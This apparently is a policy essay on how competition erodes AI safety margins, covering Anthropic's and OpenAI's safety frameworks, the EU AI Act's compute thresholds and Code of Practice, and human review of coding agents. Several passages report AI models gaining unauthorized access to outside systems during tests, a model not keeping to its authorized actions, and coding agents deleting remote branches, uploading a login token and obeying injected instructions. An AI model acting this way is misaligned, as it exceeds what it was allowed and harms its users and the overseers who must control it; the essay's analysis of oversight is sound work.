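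*Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund published by the research organisation GovAI, describes one narrow exception. Anthropic might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe and AI could help prevent it.

The October 2024 version widened the exception by no longer requiring the other developer to be a bad actor. Anthropic might now lower its safeguards if any other developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent protection. In that case, Anthropic would invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate the risk. The summary in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still called the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards.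 A reader who missed the exception would have thought the commitment was unconditional.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, dropped that wording. The new policy separates the safeguards Anthropic will maintain whatever its rivals do from those it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic still promises the level 3 protections against chemical and biological weapons, which were already in place. Security strong enough to stop a state from stealing a model is now only a recommendation, though the old policy had set it as a future requirement for Anthropic itself.

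| Version | If a rival has weaker safeguards | If Anthropic's own safeguards are not ready |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | No change, except in an extreme emergency | Anthropic must pause training or delay release |
| 2.0, October 2024 | Anthropic may lower its own | Anthropic must not train or deploy, unless it uses the exception for rivals |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Anthropic need not adopt the stronger safeguards it recommends | Anthropic must delay only in certain competitive situations |

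Williams and Freund point out that this reverses Anthropic's starting position. The company used to start from strong safeguards and could lower them if rivals lacked similar ones. It now starts from weaker safeguards and strengthens them if its rivals strengthen theirs, or if it has a clear lead.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect from 8 July, requires the company to delay in two situations. Both concern a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses the threshold for automated AI research.

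- Anthropic has such a model or will have one imminently, and clear evidence shows that no competitor will soon follow. It must then wait until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- Strong evidence shows that every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can make a strong argument of that kind. Anthropic must then wait until its own protection is at least as good as theirs.

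Neither rule covers a close race in which one competitor's safeguards are weak or unknown. Close races are normal in the industry, since American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, in WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. A single secretive competitor would stop the second rule from applying. Anthropic concedes in the policy that it will often lack the information to tell whether either rule applies. In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks a pause appropriate, which permits caution in a close race without requiring it.

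### OpenAI's version of the clause

In April 2025, OpenAI revised its *Preparedness Framework*, which sets two thresholds for each danger it tracks. A model rated High needs strong safeguards before release, and a model rated Critical also needs them during development. The revision added a clause that lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if another developer releases a system this dangerous without comparable safeguards.

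Before making the adjustment, OpenAI must rigorously confirm that the situation has changed and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the adjustment publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

OpenAI's clause is stricter than Anthropic's 2024 exception, which applied even if a rival was only about to cross a threshold. But OpenAI itself judges whether it has met the conditions. The test of overall risk also becomes easier to pass once a dangerous system is on the market, because a second one may seem to add little risk. Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI planned to rewrite its safety rules, so the clause may change.

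### How a comparison can become a ratchet

Both clauses rely on marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what already exists. This measure makes sense for some dangers. If criminals can already get the same help from a rival's model, releasing another like it may not enable many more attacks.

The argument is weaker for a model that might sabotage its developer's work, because one company's unreliable model does not make another's less likely to fail. If each of five models has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one does is about 5 in 1,000, and every developer could correctly say that its rivals pose most of that risk.

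Repeated comparisons can also raise the risk that each company accepts. Suppose that two developers start at the same level of risk, and that each allows itself to exceed the other by 10%. The first moves to 1.1 times the starting level, the second to 1.21 times, and so on. After *n* steps the level is:

*R* = 1.1ⁿ

After eight steps the risk has more than doubled, and after ten it is 2.6 times the original. At every step, the developer that moves can truthfully say its risk is only 10% above its competitor's. A limit fixed at 10% above the starting level would have stopped the process after one step.

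Safety margins shrink even if neither company wants them to, as long as both try just to match each other, can estimate risk only to within 10%, and give themselves the benefit of the doubt. Space shuttle managers made a similar comparison when they judged new seal damage against damage they had already accepted.

OpenAI's requirement to remain more protective than its rival would prevent this compounding but still allow one large step. If OpenAI accepted 1 unit of risk, a rival accepted 10, and OpenAI had to stay at least 10% below the rival, OpenAI could move from 1 to 9. Only the condition about overall risk would prevent this, and OpenAI itself would judge whether that condition was met.

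Anthropic has added some protection against a ratchet in which each company's risk-taking justifies more by the others. When a comparison with rivals plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the risk report must be approved by both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that appoints some of the directors. Otherwise, only the chief executive and the official in charge of the policy need to approve it. Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if they add little to the risk from other companies. If it keeps that promise, readers could notice risk rising even when each comparison shows only a small increase.

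Comparing safeguards with those of rivals can also improve safety. Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match any rival's safeguard that is clearly better and costs no more than it cost the rival, though it does not promise to delay a model while it catches up. If each such improvement removed 10% of the remaining risk and every company copied it, ten improvements would leave about 35% of the original risk.

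### The case for dropping the commitment to pause

Anthropic defends the change on the grounds that no single company can control the total risk. If careful developers stop while others continue, it argues, the least careful will set the pace, and the careful ones will lose the ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic says this has not happened yet but is likely enough to prepare for. The Indian Express article *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up* reports that the company also cited the speed of AI development and the lack of agreement on federal regulation.

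The argument that a pause by Anthropic would make the world less safe depends on how much the pause would change what rivals do. If, for example, Anthropic's model adds 1 unit of risk and its rivals' models add 4, a pause cuts the total from 5 to 4, provided nothing else changes. The world becomes less safe only if the rivals' risk then rises above 5, perhaps because they hire Anthropic's researchers for other work or no longer feel pressure to match its safeguards. To make this argument, Anthropic has to believe that its presence reduces other companies' risk by more than its own models add.

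Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, offers some support for this belief. He asks recruits who chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few of them do, he writes, those companies become much more interested in the practice. He calls this a "Race to the Top" and thinks it works best when Anthropic is ahead, although he accepts that being ahead also speeds up the field.

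He is an interested party and gives no figures. Eleven other companies have adopted similar safety frameworks, and California, New York and the EU have drawn on such frameworks in their laws, which is independent evidence of influence. But most of that influence came from the versions that promised a pause, so it does not show that the promise was unnecessary.

Williams and Freund compare three options that Anthropic had:

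1. It could keep the commitment and really pause when its safeguards were inadequate. It would then fall behind, with the consequences it fears.
2. It could keep the commitment and use the exception for rivals when the time came. That would give it a reason to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot.
3. It could drop the commitment, explain why and introduce other measures.

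They prefer the third because they think honesty about constraints is better than a promise the company will not keep. They first reacted rather negatively to the new policy, particularly because of the lost commitment. They came to view it more favourably after studying the Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals, and the risk reports, which also cover some models that Anthropic uses only internally.

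The comparison does not rule out a limited commitment, such as a delay of fixed length or a minimum budget for safety work. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic could have promised minimum staffing or investment for its safety goals, or required the board to approve models above a certain level of ability.

Another defence of the new policy is that it should make it easier for Anthropic to admit that a model is dangerous. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had crossed a high threshold could force the company to buy very expensive security or stop work, so it had an incentive to find that the model had not crossed it. However, the admission is less useful if the company doesn't have to act on it.

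The Roadmap's goals are not binding, but Anthropic has met some of them. One was to build an internal method for finding ways around its biological and chemical weapons filters. The method had to be at least as good as the combined efforts of the outsiders Anthropic pays to look for such weaknesses. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, Anthropic met this goal, which it had set and assessed itself, on 6 October 2026, almost three months early.

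### What the critics object to

thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, credits Anthropic with announcing the change before it broke a promise in practice. He argues that it had still gone back on commitments that other people had relied on, which will make it harder for AI companies and governments to trust one another's promises. In a second post of the same title, thezvi calls the new policy "a plan of action, not a set of commitments". He also cites the policy analyst Peter Wildeford, who thinks voluntary self-governance will largely have failed if Anthropic does not meet the rules it recommends to others, at least while it is ahead.

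Williams and Freund share part of this concern. They had never thought a real pause likely, so they think the change removed less protection than it seemed to. But Anthropic had given the impression that the commitment was binding, and had not corrected people who read it that way. A pause would also have shown the public and governments that the company considered the danger serious. A report in which the company calls the risk unacceptable and then justifies a release would attract less attention.

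They also fear that other companies will copy the weaker commitments but not the new reports. They add that if only regulation can solve the problem, Anthropic should push for it harder than it has. Amodei has since gone further, proposing in a November 2026 essay a law that would let regulators block the training or use of models whose safety has not kept up with their abilities.

Some critics doubt the strategy as a whole. In October 2026 Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, listed actions he thought were inconsistent with Anthropic's stated caution. thezvi reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that the list included $500 billion of deals for computing power, heavy spending on automating AI research and the new safety policy. Amodei replied with choices that had cost the company money, such as strict filters on biology, a delay to its Mythos model and a refusal to sell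 to companies based in China. thezvi accepts that these choices were expensive, but thinks other considerations forced Anthropic to make several of them.

In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi objects that a company at the front draws its rivals into a race for more powerful AI as well as a race for better safeguards. He thinks the trade is good only if the safeguards are adequate, and he considers Anthropic's far from adequate. In terms of the numerical example above, Amodei thinks Anthropic's presence lowers the rivals' 4 units of risk, while thezvi thinks it may raise them, and nobody has measured the effect.

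### Shorter tests and a narrower security standard

Competition can also reduce a safety margin without any written clause about rivals. In April 2025, the Financial Times article *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* reported that OpenAI had given staff and outside testers only days to examine its newest models, compared with several months in the past. Its sources, who included people who had tested the models, blamed pressure to release quickly. Testers had six months to examine GPT-4, released in 2023, and one said that some of its dangerous abilities had emerged only after two months.

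OpenAI replied that it had made its testing more efficient, partly through automation, and that it still tested models thoroughly for catastrophic risks. Its head of safety systems said the company had a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

Both accounts may be accurate. Automation can finish in an afternoon tests that once took a team weeks, so fewer days do not necessarily mean less testing. But it mainly speeds up tests that somebody has already designed. If people need two months of exploration to discover an unexpected ability, they will miss it in a one-week evaluation, however quickly the standard tests run. That month, METR said it had evaluated OpenAI's o3 in a relatively short time.

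On 14 May 2025, Anthropic narrowed its level 3 security standard, which requires protection against many kinds of thieves who might steal a model's weights. The standard had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning employees whom a government has recruited or coerced. Anthropic amended a footnote to exclude all state-compromised insiders, as well as sophisticated insiders acting on their own account. It called this a minor revision.

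Eight days later Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model for which it activated the level 3 safeguards. The standard protecting the model was therefore narrower than the one in the policy at the start of that month. The dates alone do not show that the release prompted the change.

Anthropic gives its reasons in the policy's record of changes:

- Its main concern about weapons was that large numbers of people might use a model without filters. That was more likely to happen because someone found a general way around the filters than because someone stole the model.
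- Few employees would be capable of stealing the weights, so they did not significantly affect the level of risk.
- Its concern about automated AI research was that a model might sabotage work inside the company, which does not require theft.

The last reason is limited but sound, because better protection against thieves does little to stop a model that the company itself is running. The other two are more open to challenge. A single employee could steal a model, and publishing the weights would give every user an unfiltered copy. Anthropic can repair a filter that someone has bypassed, but it cannot recall a published model. Its argument therefore depends on insider theft being very unlikely, and Anthropic published no estimate of that probability.

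The 2026 policy again addresses threats from insiders. For models that cross the threshold for automated AI research, Anthropic recommends that developers across the industry guard even against malicious employees with the highest level of access, including the chief executive. Anthropic's own plan includes logging all critical work on AI development and using AI to search the logs for suspicious behaviour.

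### The pauses of August and September 2026

In the summer of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both disclosed that their models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during tests. The decisions that followed restored some safety margin.

On 7 August OpenAI said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, had reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra*. On 1 September it rated Astra Critical, the first time it had rated any model that high. It reserved the full cyber abilities for a small group of testers, according to Axios. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, so most customers cannot use one of the abilities in which OpenAI claims Astra leads.

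OpenAI also slowed its training. Its *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a two-week pause in the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release. In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and a score for each attempt shapes its later behaviour. OpenAI delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August. In late September it announced a much broader pause, covering other training, testing and any use of tools by its most capable models. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI would resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards.

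A few days later, OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorized to do.

Anthropic stopped outside cyber evaluations of its models and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments, the simulated settings in which models practise. It announced both changes on 31 August in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* and said the pause on the environments had lasted several weeks.

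These decisions are evidence that competition does not always override safety commitments. Each one delayed work and gave rivals a chance to get ahead, and neither company cited a competitor's weaker safeguards as a reason to continue. But the incidents had also made continuing commercially riskier, because a company whose models break into other people's systems risks lawsuits and new regulation. OpenAI's shelved release is the clearest case of a safety margin kept in advance, because the company acted on its own tests before the public had the model.

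### Anthropic's threshold and its delay in November

Anthropic then reached the threshold its new policy treats as most serious. The company counts the threshold as met if the rate of progress doubles, or if AI could replace all its researchers and research engineers at competitive cost. In July it had narrowed the first test so that steady or slowing progress no longer counts, even if progress would have been far slower without AI, because such a trend gives less reason to expect a runaway acceleration.

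At the start of November, Anthropic told prospective investors that it might soon meet the threshold. UA.News' *Anthropic may near AI self-improvement threshold* reports that the company also admitted it had not always promptly noticed a significant acceleration. Anthropic was considering revising its policy again to preserve human control over the development of its most advanced models.

On 10 November Anthropic said that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the filing, which bases the decision on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". On 9 November, in a document about its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had said that it did not think the model itself met the threshold, though it was uncertain. Zinner notes that both statements can be true, since one concerns a single model and the other the company's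 research as a whole.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR had access to extensive private data, and Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the published review. Separately, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and attributed much of the increase to AI.

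Anthropic's announcement fits the argument that a company will admit a danger more readily if the admission does not force it to stop. Anthropic declared the threshold met less than nine months after removing the automatic consequences of meeting it, and under a definition it had recently made harder to satisfy. But the announcement is weak evidence, because AI had also advanced and a company selling shares can face legal claims if it hides an important risk.

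The old policy required Anthropic to provide at least level 4 security at the comparable threshold, or pause if it could not, unless it used its exception for rivals. Under version 3.4, Anthropic must pursue its own safety goals and report on them. It must also obtain an outside review if it removes important information from a risk report on such a model. It must delay only in the competitive situations described earlier.

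On 30 November Amodei nevertheless announced the training delay, which lasts until at least January. Mathur reports that the company was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety work and had set up restricted computing clusters to protect its most sensitive models. It had also found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems, a number Amodei considered typical of what AI was finding across the industry.

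Besides pausing general releases, Anthropic had delayed full internal use of one frontier model. Amodei called the delays costly, according to Eadicicco. Eleven days earlier, Anthropic had completed the largest stock market flotation on record, which raised $81 billion and gave it public shareholders who could object to the delays. Its shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, WPXI reports. One day's trading cannot show what investors thought of the delays, but the rise gives no sign that they punished the company.

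Amodei also introduced a 14-day waiting period before Anthropic uses a new frontier model to improve later ones. In the same essay he recommended 60 to 90 days, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. If each generation must wait before it helps build the next, a 14-day wait allows at most 26 generations a year, and a wait of 60 to 90 days allows at most four to six. At one generation every four months, the 14-day wait would lengthen the cycle by only about 12%. It would slow development seriously only if AI made the cycle much faster, which is what Amodei wants to prevent.

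He said that Anthropic might lengthen the waiting period over time and would extend the training delay if its safety and security work had not made enough progress by January. Anthropic would make both decisions itself.

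## The EU AI Act: cut-offs, exemptions and a required margin

Anthropic and OpenAI can change their own frameworks but not the European Union's AI Act. Since August 2025 the Act has required companies that release the most advanced general-purpose models in the EU to test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against attackers. Companies can show that they comply by following a Code of Practice, which requires a safety margin but lets each company choose its size.

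### The line at 10²⁵ operations

These duties apply to models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for risks that are specific to the most advanced models and could have a significant impact across the EU. A model is in this class if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Because capabilities are hard to measure, the Act presumes that a general-purpose model has capabilities at that level if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

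Because the threshold is measured in compute, a company can predict whether it will cross it. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), companies should estimate total compute before the main training run starts. If the estimate is above the threshold, the company must notify the Commission within two weeks, even though the model does not exist yet.

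A company that notifies the Commission can argue that its model is an exception, for example by submitting test results or forecasts that place the model well behind the most advanced ones. The burden of proof is on the company, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. It can't claim an exception on the grounds that its safeguards make the model harmless, because the Commission regards safeguards as part of those duties.

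The Commission can also designate a model below the cut-off if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models above it. It may do so on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. The company can ask for a reassessment from six months after the designation, but only if it has new reasons.

The power to designate matters because training methods improve while the threshold stays the same. If better methods tripled what developers get from each operation every year, the rate Anthropic uses as an illustration, a model trained two years from now with just under 10²⁵ operations would be about as capable as one trained with nearly 9 × 10²⁵ today. The Commission can also change the threshold through secondary legislation.

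The comparison with the most advanced models has the opposite weakness, because the European Commission does not tie it to a fixed level of ability and expects the level to change over time. A company might therefore win an exception for a model that would have been among the best two years earlier, even though it could help an attacker as much as it could then. Whether that is safe depends on how much defences have improved since.

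A lower threshold, 10²³ operations, helps to decide whether a model counts as general-purpose. The law firm Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) notes that the Commission first proposed 10²². The Commission raised the figure tenfold because the smaller models behind its first proposal were research projects by universities and non-profits, which it did not consider typical of the models the Act should cover.

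### A model just below the line

Developers often estimate training computation by multiplying the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) by the number of tokens (fragments of words) it learns from, and then by six. For a model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, that gives:

6 × (1 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 9 × 10²⁴

An estimate of 9 × 10²⁴ is 10% below the 10²⁵ line, so the company does not have to notify anyone. But the European Commission accepts estimates that a company believes are accurate to within 30%. The true figure could be from 6.3 × 10²⁴ to 1.17 × 10²⁵, and the upper end is over the line. To be sure of staying below it, the company would need an estimate of no more than about 7.7 × 10²⁴.

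The guidelines do not require that margin. They apply the threshold to the estimate itself, so a company that estimates 1.1 × 10²⁵ must notify even though the true figure may be lower. This is fairer than the conformity factor for diesel cars, which raised the limit for everyone. Still, a company with an estimate close to 10²⁵ has an incentive to choose assumptions that keep the estimate below the threshold. The main check is that the company must document those assumptions and their uncertainty.

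The company also has to keep counting computation after the main training run. The total includes later fine-tuning and the computation used to generate private training data, including samples the company throws away. The Commission treats further training by the same company as part of the same model's life, even after release. If this company plans further training that will add 1.5 × 10²⁴ operations, the total will reach 1.05 × 10²⁵, and it must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that.

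When a small model is trained to imitate a larger one, a process called distillation, the Commission does not count the computation that trained the larger model. A model with a total of 9 × 10²⁴ operations may therefore get much of its ability from one that took ten times as much. The Commission also excludes computation spent on safety tests, which is easier to justify because thorough testing could otherwise push a model over the threshold.

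A model trained with less than 10²⁵ floating-point operations still legally counts as having systemic risk if its capabilities match those of the most advanced models. But its developer has no duty to notify the Commission, which may have to find the model itself.

### Companies that modify another company's model

According to the European Commission's guidelines, a company that adapts another company's model becomes the provider of the modified model, and takes on a provider's duties, only if it changes the model significantly. The rough test is whether the modification took more than a third of the computation used to train the original. If the company can neither find out nor estimate how much computation the original took, it uses a third of the relevant threshold instead.

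| Operations used to train the original | Operations added by another company | One-third line | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10²⁵ | 2 × 10²⁴ | 1 × 10²⁵ | The second company does not become a provider |
| 3 × 10²⁵ | 1.2 × 10²⁵ | 1 × 10²⁵ | It becomes a provider and must notify the Commission |
| Unknown, but the model has systemic risk | 4 × 10²⁴ | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | It becomes a provider and must notify the Commission |
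| 9 × 10²⁴ | 2 × 10²⁴ | 3 × 10²⁴ | It does not become a provider, although the total is 1.1 × 10²⁵ |

In the last example, training the finished model took more than 10²⁵ operations in total, but neither company clearly has to notify the Commission. If the original developer had done the extra training itself, it would have had to notify the Commission. The Commission could still intervene, because the one-third test is not a fixed rule but an indication.

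The test is relative because training a large model on a given amount of new data takes more computation than training a small one, so a large model would reach a fixed threshold with less data. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently reach a third and describes the test as mainly forward-looking.

A more serious weakness is that the danger of a modification does not depend on how much computation it uses. Training away a model's refusals takes far less than a third of the original training computation, yet it could make the model much more useful to someone who wants to build a weapon.

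### What the Code requires of a margin

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets out one way to meet the Act's duties for models with systemic risk. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues drafted it as independent experts appointed by the Commission. Companies that do not sign the Code must show in some other way that they comply, and they may receive more requests for information.

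Signatories must define tiers for each main risk, based on what a model can do. The tiers have to be measurable, and at least one must lie beyond anything the model has reached. The company then decides whether the risk is acceptable, and must leave a safety margin when it does so. Measure 4.1 of the Code requires this margin to "be appropriate for the systemic risk" and to take account of uncertainty about:

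- the sources of risk, since a model's capabilities may improve after the assessment;
- the assessment itself, since testers may not have brought out everything the model can do, or similar assessments may have been wrong before;
- the safeguards, since someone may get around them or switch them off.

Anthropic's 2023 buffer was meant to cover the first two, but not the failure of safeguards. The mention of earlier assessments gives companies a reason to check their old predictions against what happened. A company whose forecasts were as inaccurate as the experts' forecasts for the biology trial would need a wide margin.

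The Code does not give a number, a unit or a method for calculating the margin. Suppose two companies use the same virology test. The first sets its tier at a score of 50% and keeps a margin of 5 points, so it strengthens its safeguards at 45%. The second sets its tier at 70% and keeps a margin of 20 points, so it strengthens them at 50%. The second company's margin is four times as wide, but its safeguards come later. A reader who knows only the size of each margin can't tell which company is more cautious.

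Signatories therefore also have to justify their tiers. For every model, Samwald and colleagues also require a report that explains why the risks are acceptable, details the margin and lists foreseeable conditions under which the explanation would no longer hold. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, sees the full report, except anything national security law requires the company to remove. The AI Office can therefore compare companies' margins, but outsiders usually can't because the public sees a summary at most.

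Two other rules limit how a company can use up its margin. The Code describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most tests, whereas OpenAI's testers reportedly had only days in early 2025. Signatories can still rewrite their standards, but each time they change their frameworks they must record how and why, and tell the regulator.

A signatory may develop, release or use a model only if it has judged the risks acceptable. This resembles the commitment to pause that Anthropic has dropped. The measure makes no exception for a close race with competitors. But companies write their own criteria for acceptable risk, so one could try to include a comparison with its rivals.

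Anthropic and Google both signed the Code in 2025. Neither gives a figure for its margin in the frameworks discussed earlier. The Code allows this as long as they explain the margin to the AI Office.

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), written for an imaginary developer, shows that test intervals and capability thresholds are easier to specify than margins. It calls for quick tests at every doubling of effective compute, half the interval in Anthropic's old 4x rule. If effective compute grew 10x a year, that would mean a test about every 3.6 months. An August 2025 version set a cyberattack tier at the point where a model solves half of the challenges that take a typical human expert eight hours. The summary of that version says only that the margin should depend on the level of uncertainty. METR does not present the example as good enough to reduce risks to an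 acceptable level.

### From the third draft to the final text

The drafters had already moved away from fixed measures by March 2025. LexisNexis (2025) describes their third draft as a shift from prescriptive rules towards results, with no key performance indicators. *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues, 2025) had 16 commitments on safety and security, and the final text has ten. The drop alone means little, because the drafters merged some commitments and moved others into the detailed measures.

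The security requirement changed more visibly. In the third draft, companies had to protect unreleased model weights to at least level 3 on RAND's scale, and to higher levels in some cases. In the final text, each company sets its own security goal, but the goal must still cover insiders and criminal groups without state backing. The glossary describes such a group as equivalent to about ten experienced professionals spending several months and up to €1 million on one operation. RAND describes the attackers for its level 3 in nearly the same terms, so most of the minimum remains, although the final text no longer names level 3 or the higher levels.

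The final text also exempts a model from the security commitment if it is less capable than at least one model that anyone can download. There is little point in guarding weights when a thief could get better ones for free. But this means that when one company publishes a powerful model, other companies' weaker models can become exempt. The Code also does not specify how to compare models that are good at different things, though a model that is weaker overall might still be better at biology.

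The wording on the decision to go ahead became slightly firmer between the third draft and the final commitment. In the draft, companies committed to using their risk assessment "to inform the decision", while the final version requires them to base the decision on it.

### Models judged similarly safe

A company does not have to repeat everything for each new model. If a model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one, called the safe reference model, the Code spares it several duties:

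- The company does not need outside experts to test the model before release.
- It does not have to give outside evaluators free access afterwards.
- It does not have to update its report to the AI Office every six months, if the model is similarly safe for every identified risk.
- It does not have to publish a summary of the report.

To qualify, the new model must not raise any materially different risk scenario, and its scores on relevant quick tests must be no higher than the reference model's, within a negligible error. The company must also know of no other difference that would materially increase the risk. If the company lacks information or its measurements are uncertain, Samwald and colleagues require "a sufficiently wide safety margin" in the comparison.

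The exemption has a good purpose because qualified outside testers are scarce. Asking them to test a slightly cheaper version of an old model from scratch would waste time they could better spend examining models with new abilities.

The rule for choosing a reference model is less reassuring. The model must normally have passed a full assessment, but one that was on the market before the Code appeared in July 2025 also qualifies if the company knows it well and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. Boeing's angle-of-attack sensors also had a long record, but it came from a different role than the one MCAS gave them.

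Small gains in capability could also add up, as they can when rivals keep comparing themselves with each other. The Code lets a company disregard a minor gain if it does not materially increase the risk, and the new model could then become the reference for the next. Ten successive gains of 3% would make the last model 34% more capable than the first reference. The Code does not clearly rule this out, but comparing every model with the first reference would prevent it.

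If a reference model loses its status, for instance because someone discovers a new danger in it, the company has six months to find another or carry out the duties it skipped. By then, customers may have been using the newer model for a long time.

### Powers and fines

The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. From that date it can demand information, test models itself, order a company to add safeguards and have a model withdrawn from the market. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

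For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine is €600 million, or 3% of turnover. For companies with a turnover below €500 million, the maximum is €15 million, which is more than a year's revenue for a start-up with annual sales of €10 million. The Commission can set a lower fine, and it may count adherence to the Code in a company's favour.

The year without fines gave companies time to prepare and the AI Office time to learn, but it also let companies miss deadlines without being fined. Models released before August 2025 have even longer to comply, until August 2027, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Their developers also do not have to retrain them to make up for past actions if doing so is impossible or would be a disproportionate burden.

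The Commission has promised a gradual and cooperative approach. It encourages companies to talk to the AI Office while they are still training a model, and it accepts that outside testers may use inconsistent methods at first. Early contact could reveal a problem before release, when fixing it costs less. But the NRC's experience at Davis-Besse shows that an agency that wants to spare a company unnecessary expense may wait too long for proof of a problem.

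### Should small developers be exempt?

The Act sets its threshold by training computation, so a start-up whose model exceeds 10²⁵ floating-point operations has the same basic duties as Google. The Code mainly reduces the paperwork. Smaller companies may put less detail in their reports, make one board member responsible for oversight instead of a committee, and ask the AI Office for help with outside testing.

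The heaviest duties in California's SB 53 apply only to developers that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations and that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

The argument for an exemption is that much of the cost of compliance is fixed. If testing and documentation cost €2 million a year, that is 20% of revenue for a company that takes in €10 million and 0.01% for one that takes in €20 billion. Heavy obligations could push out new developers and leave the market to a few large ones. The drafters of the Code also expected only a small number of companies to build models with systemic risk, so relief for the smallest of them would affect few models.

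However, a dangerous model is just as dangerous when its developer is small, and a company doesn't have to be large to cross the line. On chips that each perform 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and rent for $2 an hour, reaching the EU's line of 10²⁵ operations would take about 7 million chip-hours and cost about $14 million. Reaching California's line would cost about $140 million. Some start-ups can raise that much before they have any revenue, and they usually have fewer people to test a model, watch for misuse or prevent theft.

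Smaller companies may also want stricter rules for large ones. Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly shared models, commented on the third draft in *EU AI Act*. It welcomes the effort to make release decisions more transparent, but warns that weaker transparency requirements overall are a concern for smaller actors, including developers. A company that builds its product on someone else's model must rely on what that model's developer discloses.

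The Code's approach is easier to defend than a full exemption because a small company can write a shorter report but must still test its model and keep a margin. The disadvantage is that the AI Office gets less information from a shorter report, and it will often know least about a company that has never released such a model before.

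## Coding agents: human review when output doubles

The EU's Code of Practice covers companies that build AI models. Companies that use those models to write software keep their own safety margins. Many require a person to review every code change or to approve each risky action by a coding agent, which is an AI model set up to write code, run commands and edit files largely by itself. At one company that doubled its output per developer with AI tools, the share of code changes reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%. In a test by Anthropic, people asked to approve an agent's actions one by one missed most of the dangerous ones.

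### What the reviewer is for

Programmers usually submit a change as a pull request, a proposal to merge new code into the shared version. A colleague reads it, may ask for corrections, and approves it. The review should catch defects before they reach customers. It also means that someone besides the person who wrote the code understands it.

Approving an agent's actions is a separate check. Programmers can usually undo a bad change to code, but a command can delete a database or send a password to a stranger within seconds. Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, lists incidents inside the company in *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. One agent misread an instruction and deleted branches (parallel versions of the code) from a remote server. Another uploaded an engineer's login token to a computing cluster. Anthropic blames the incidents on overeager agents that went further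 than the user intended. The person approving actions should also stop an agent that misjudges what a command will affect or obeys instructions an attacker has hidden in a web page (prompt injection).

Review is the first workload to grow because AI helps people write code faster but doesn't help them read it faster. Suppose a reviewer has 10 hours a week for 20 changes, or 30 minutes for each. If output rises to 2.09 times its old level, the reviewer has about 42 changes and 14 minutes for each. To keep spending 30 minutes, the reviewer would need almost 21 hours a week, or the company would need about twice as many reviewers. Otherwise the reviewer has to read faster or skip about half the changes. If the reviewer reads faster, the company can still truthfully say that a person reviews every change.

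### A company that met its target

The factor of 2.09 comes from *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* by He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), a study of one mid-sized software company. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told staff to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within twelve months. The company did not limit spending on AI tools. The researchers obtained records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

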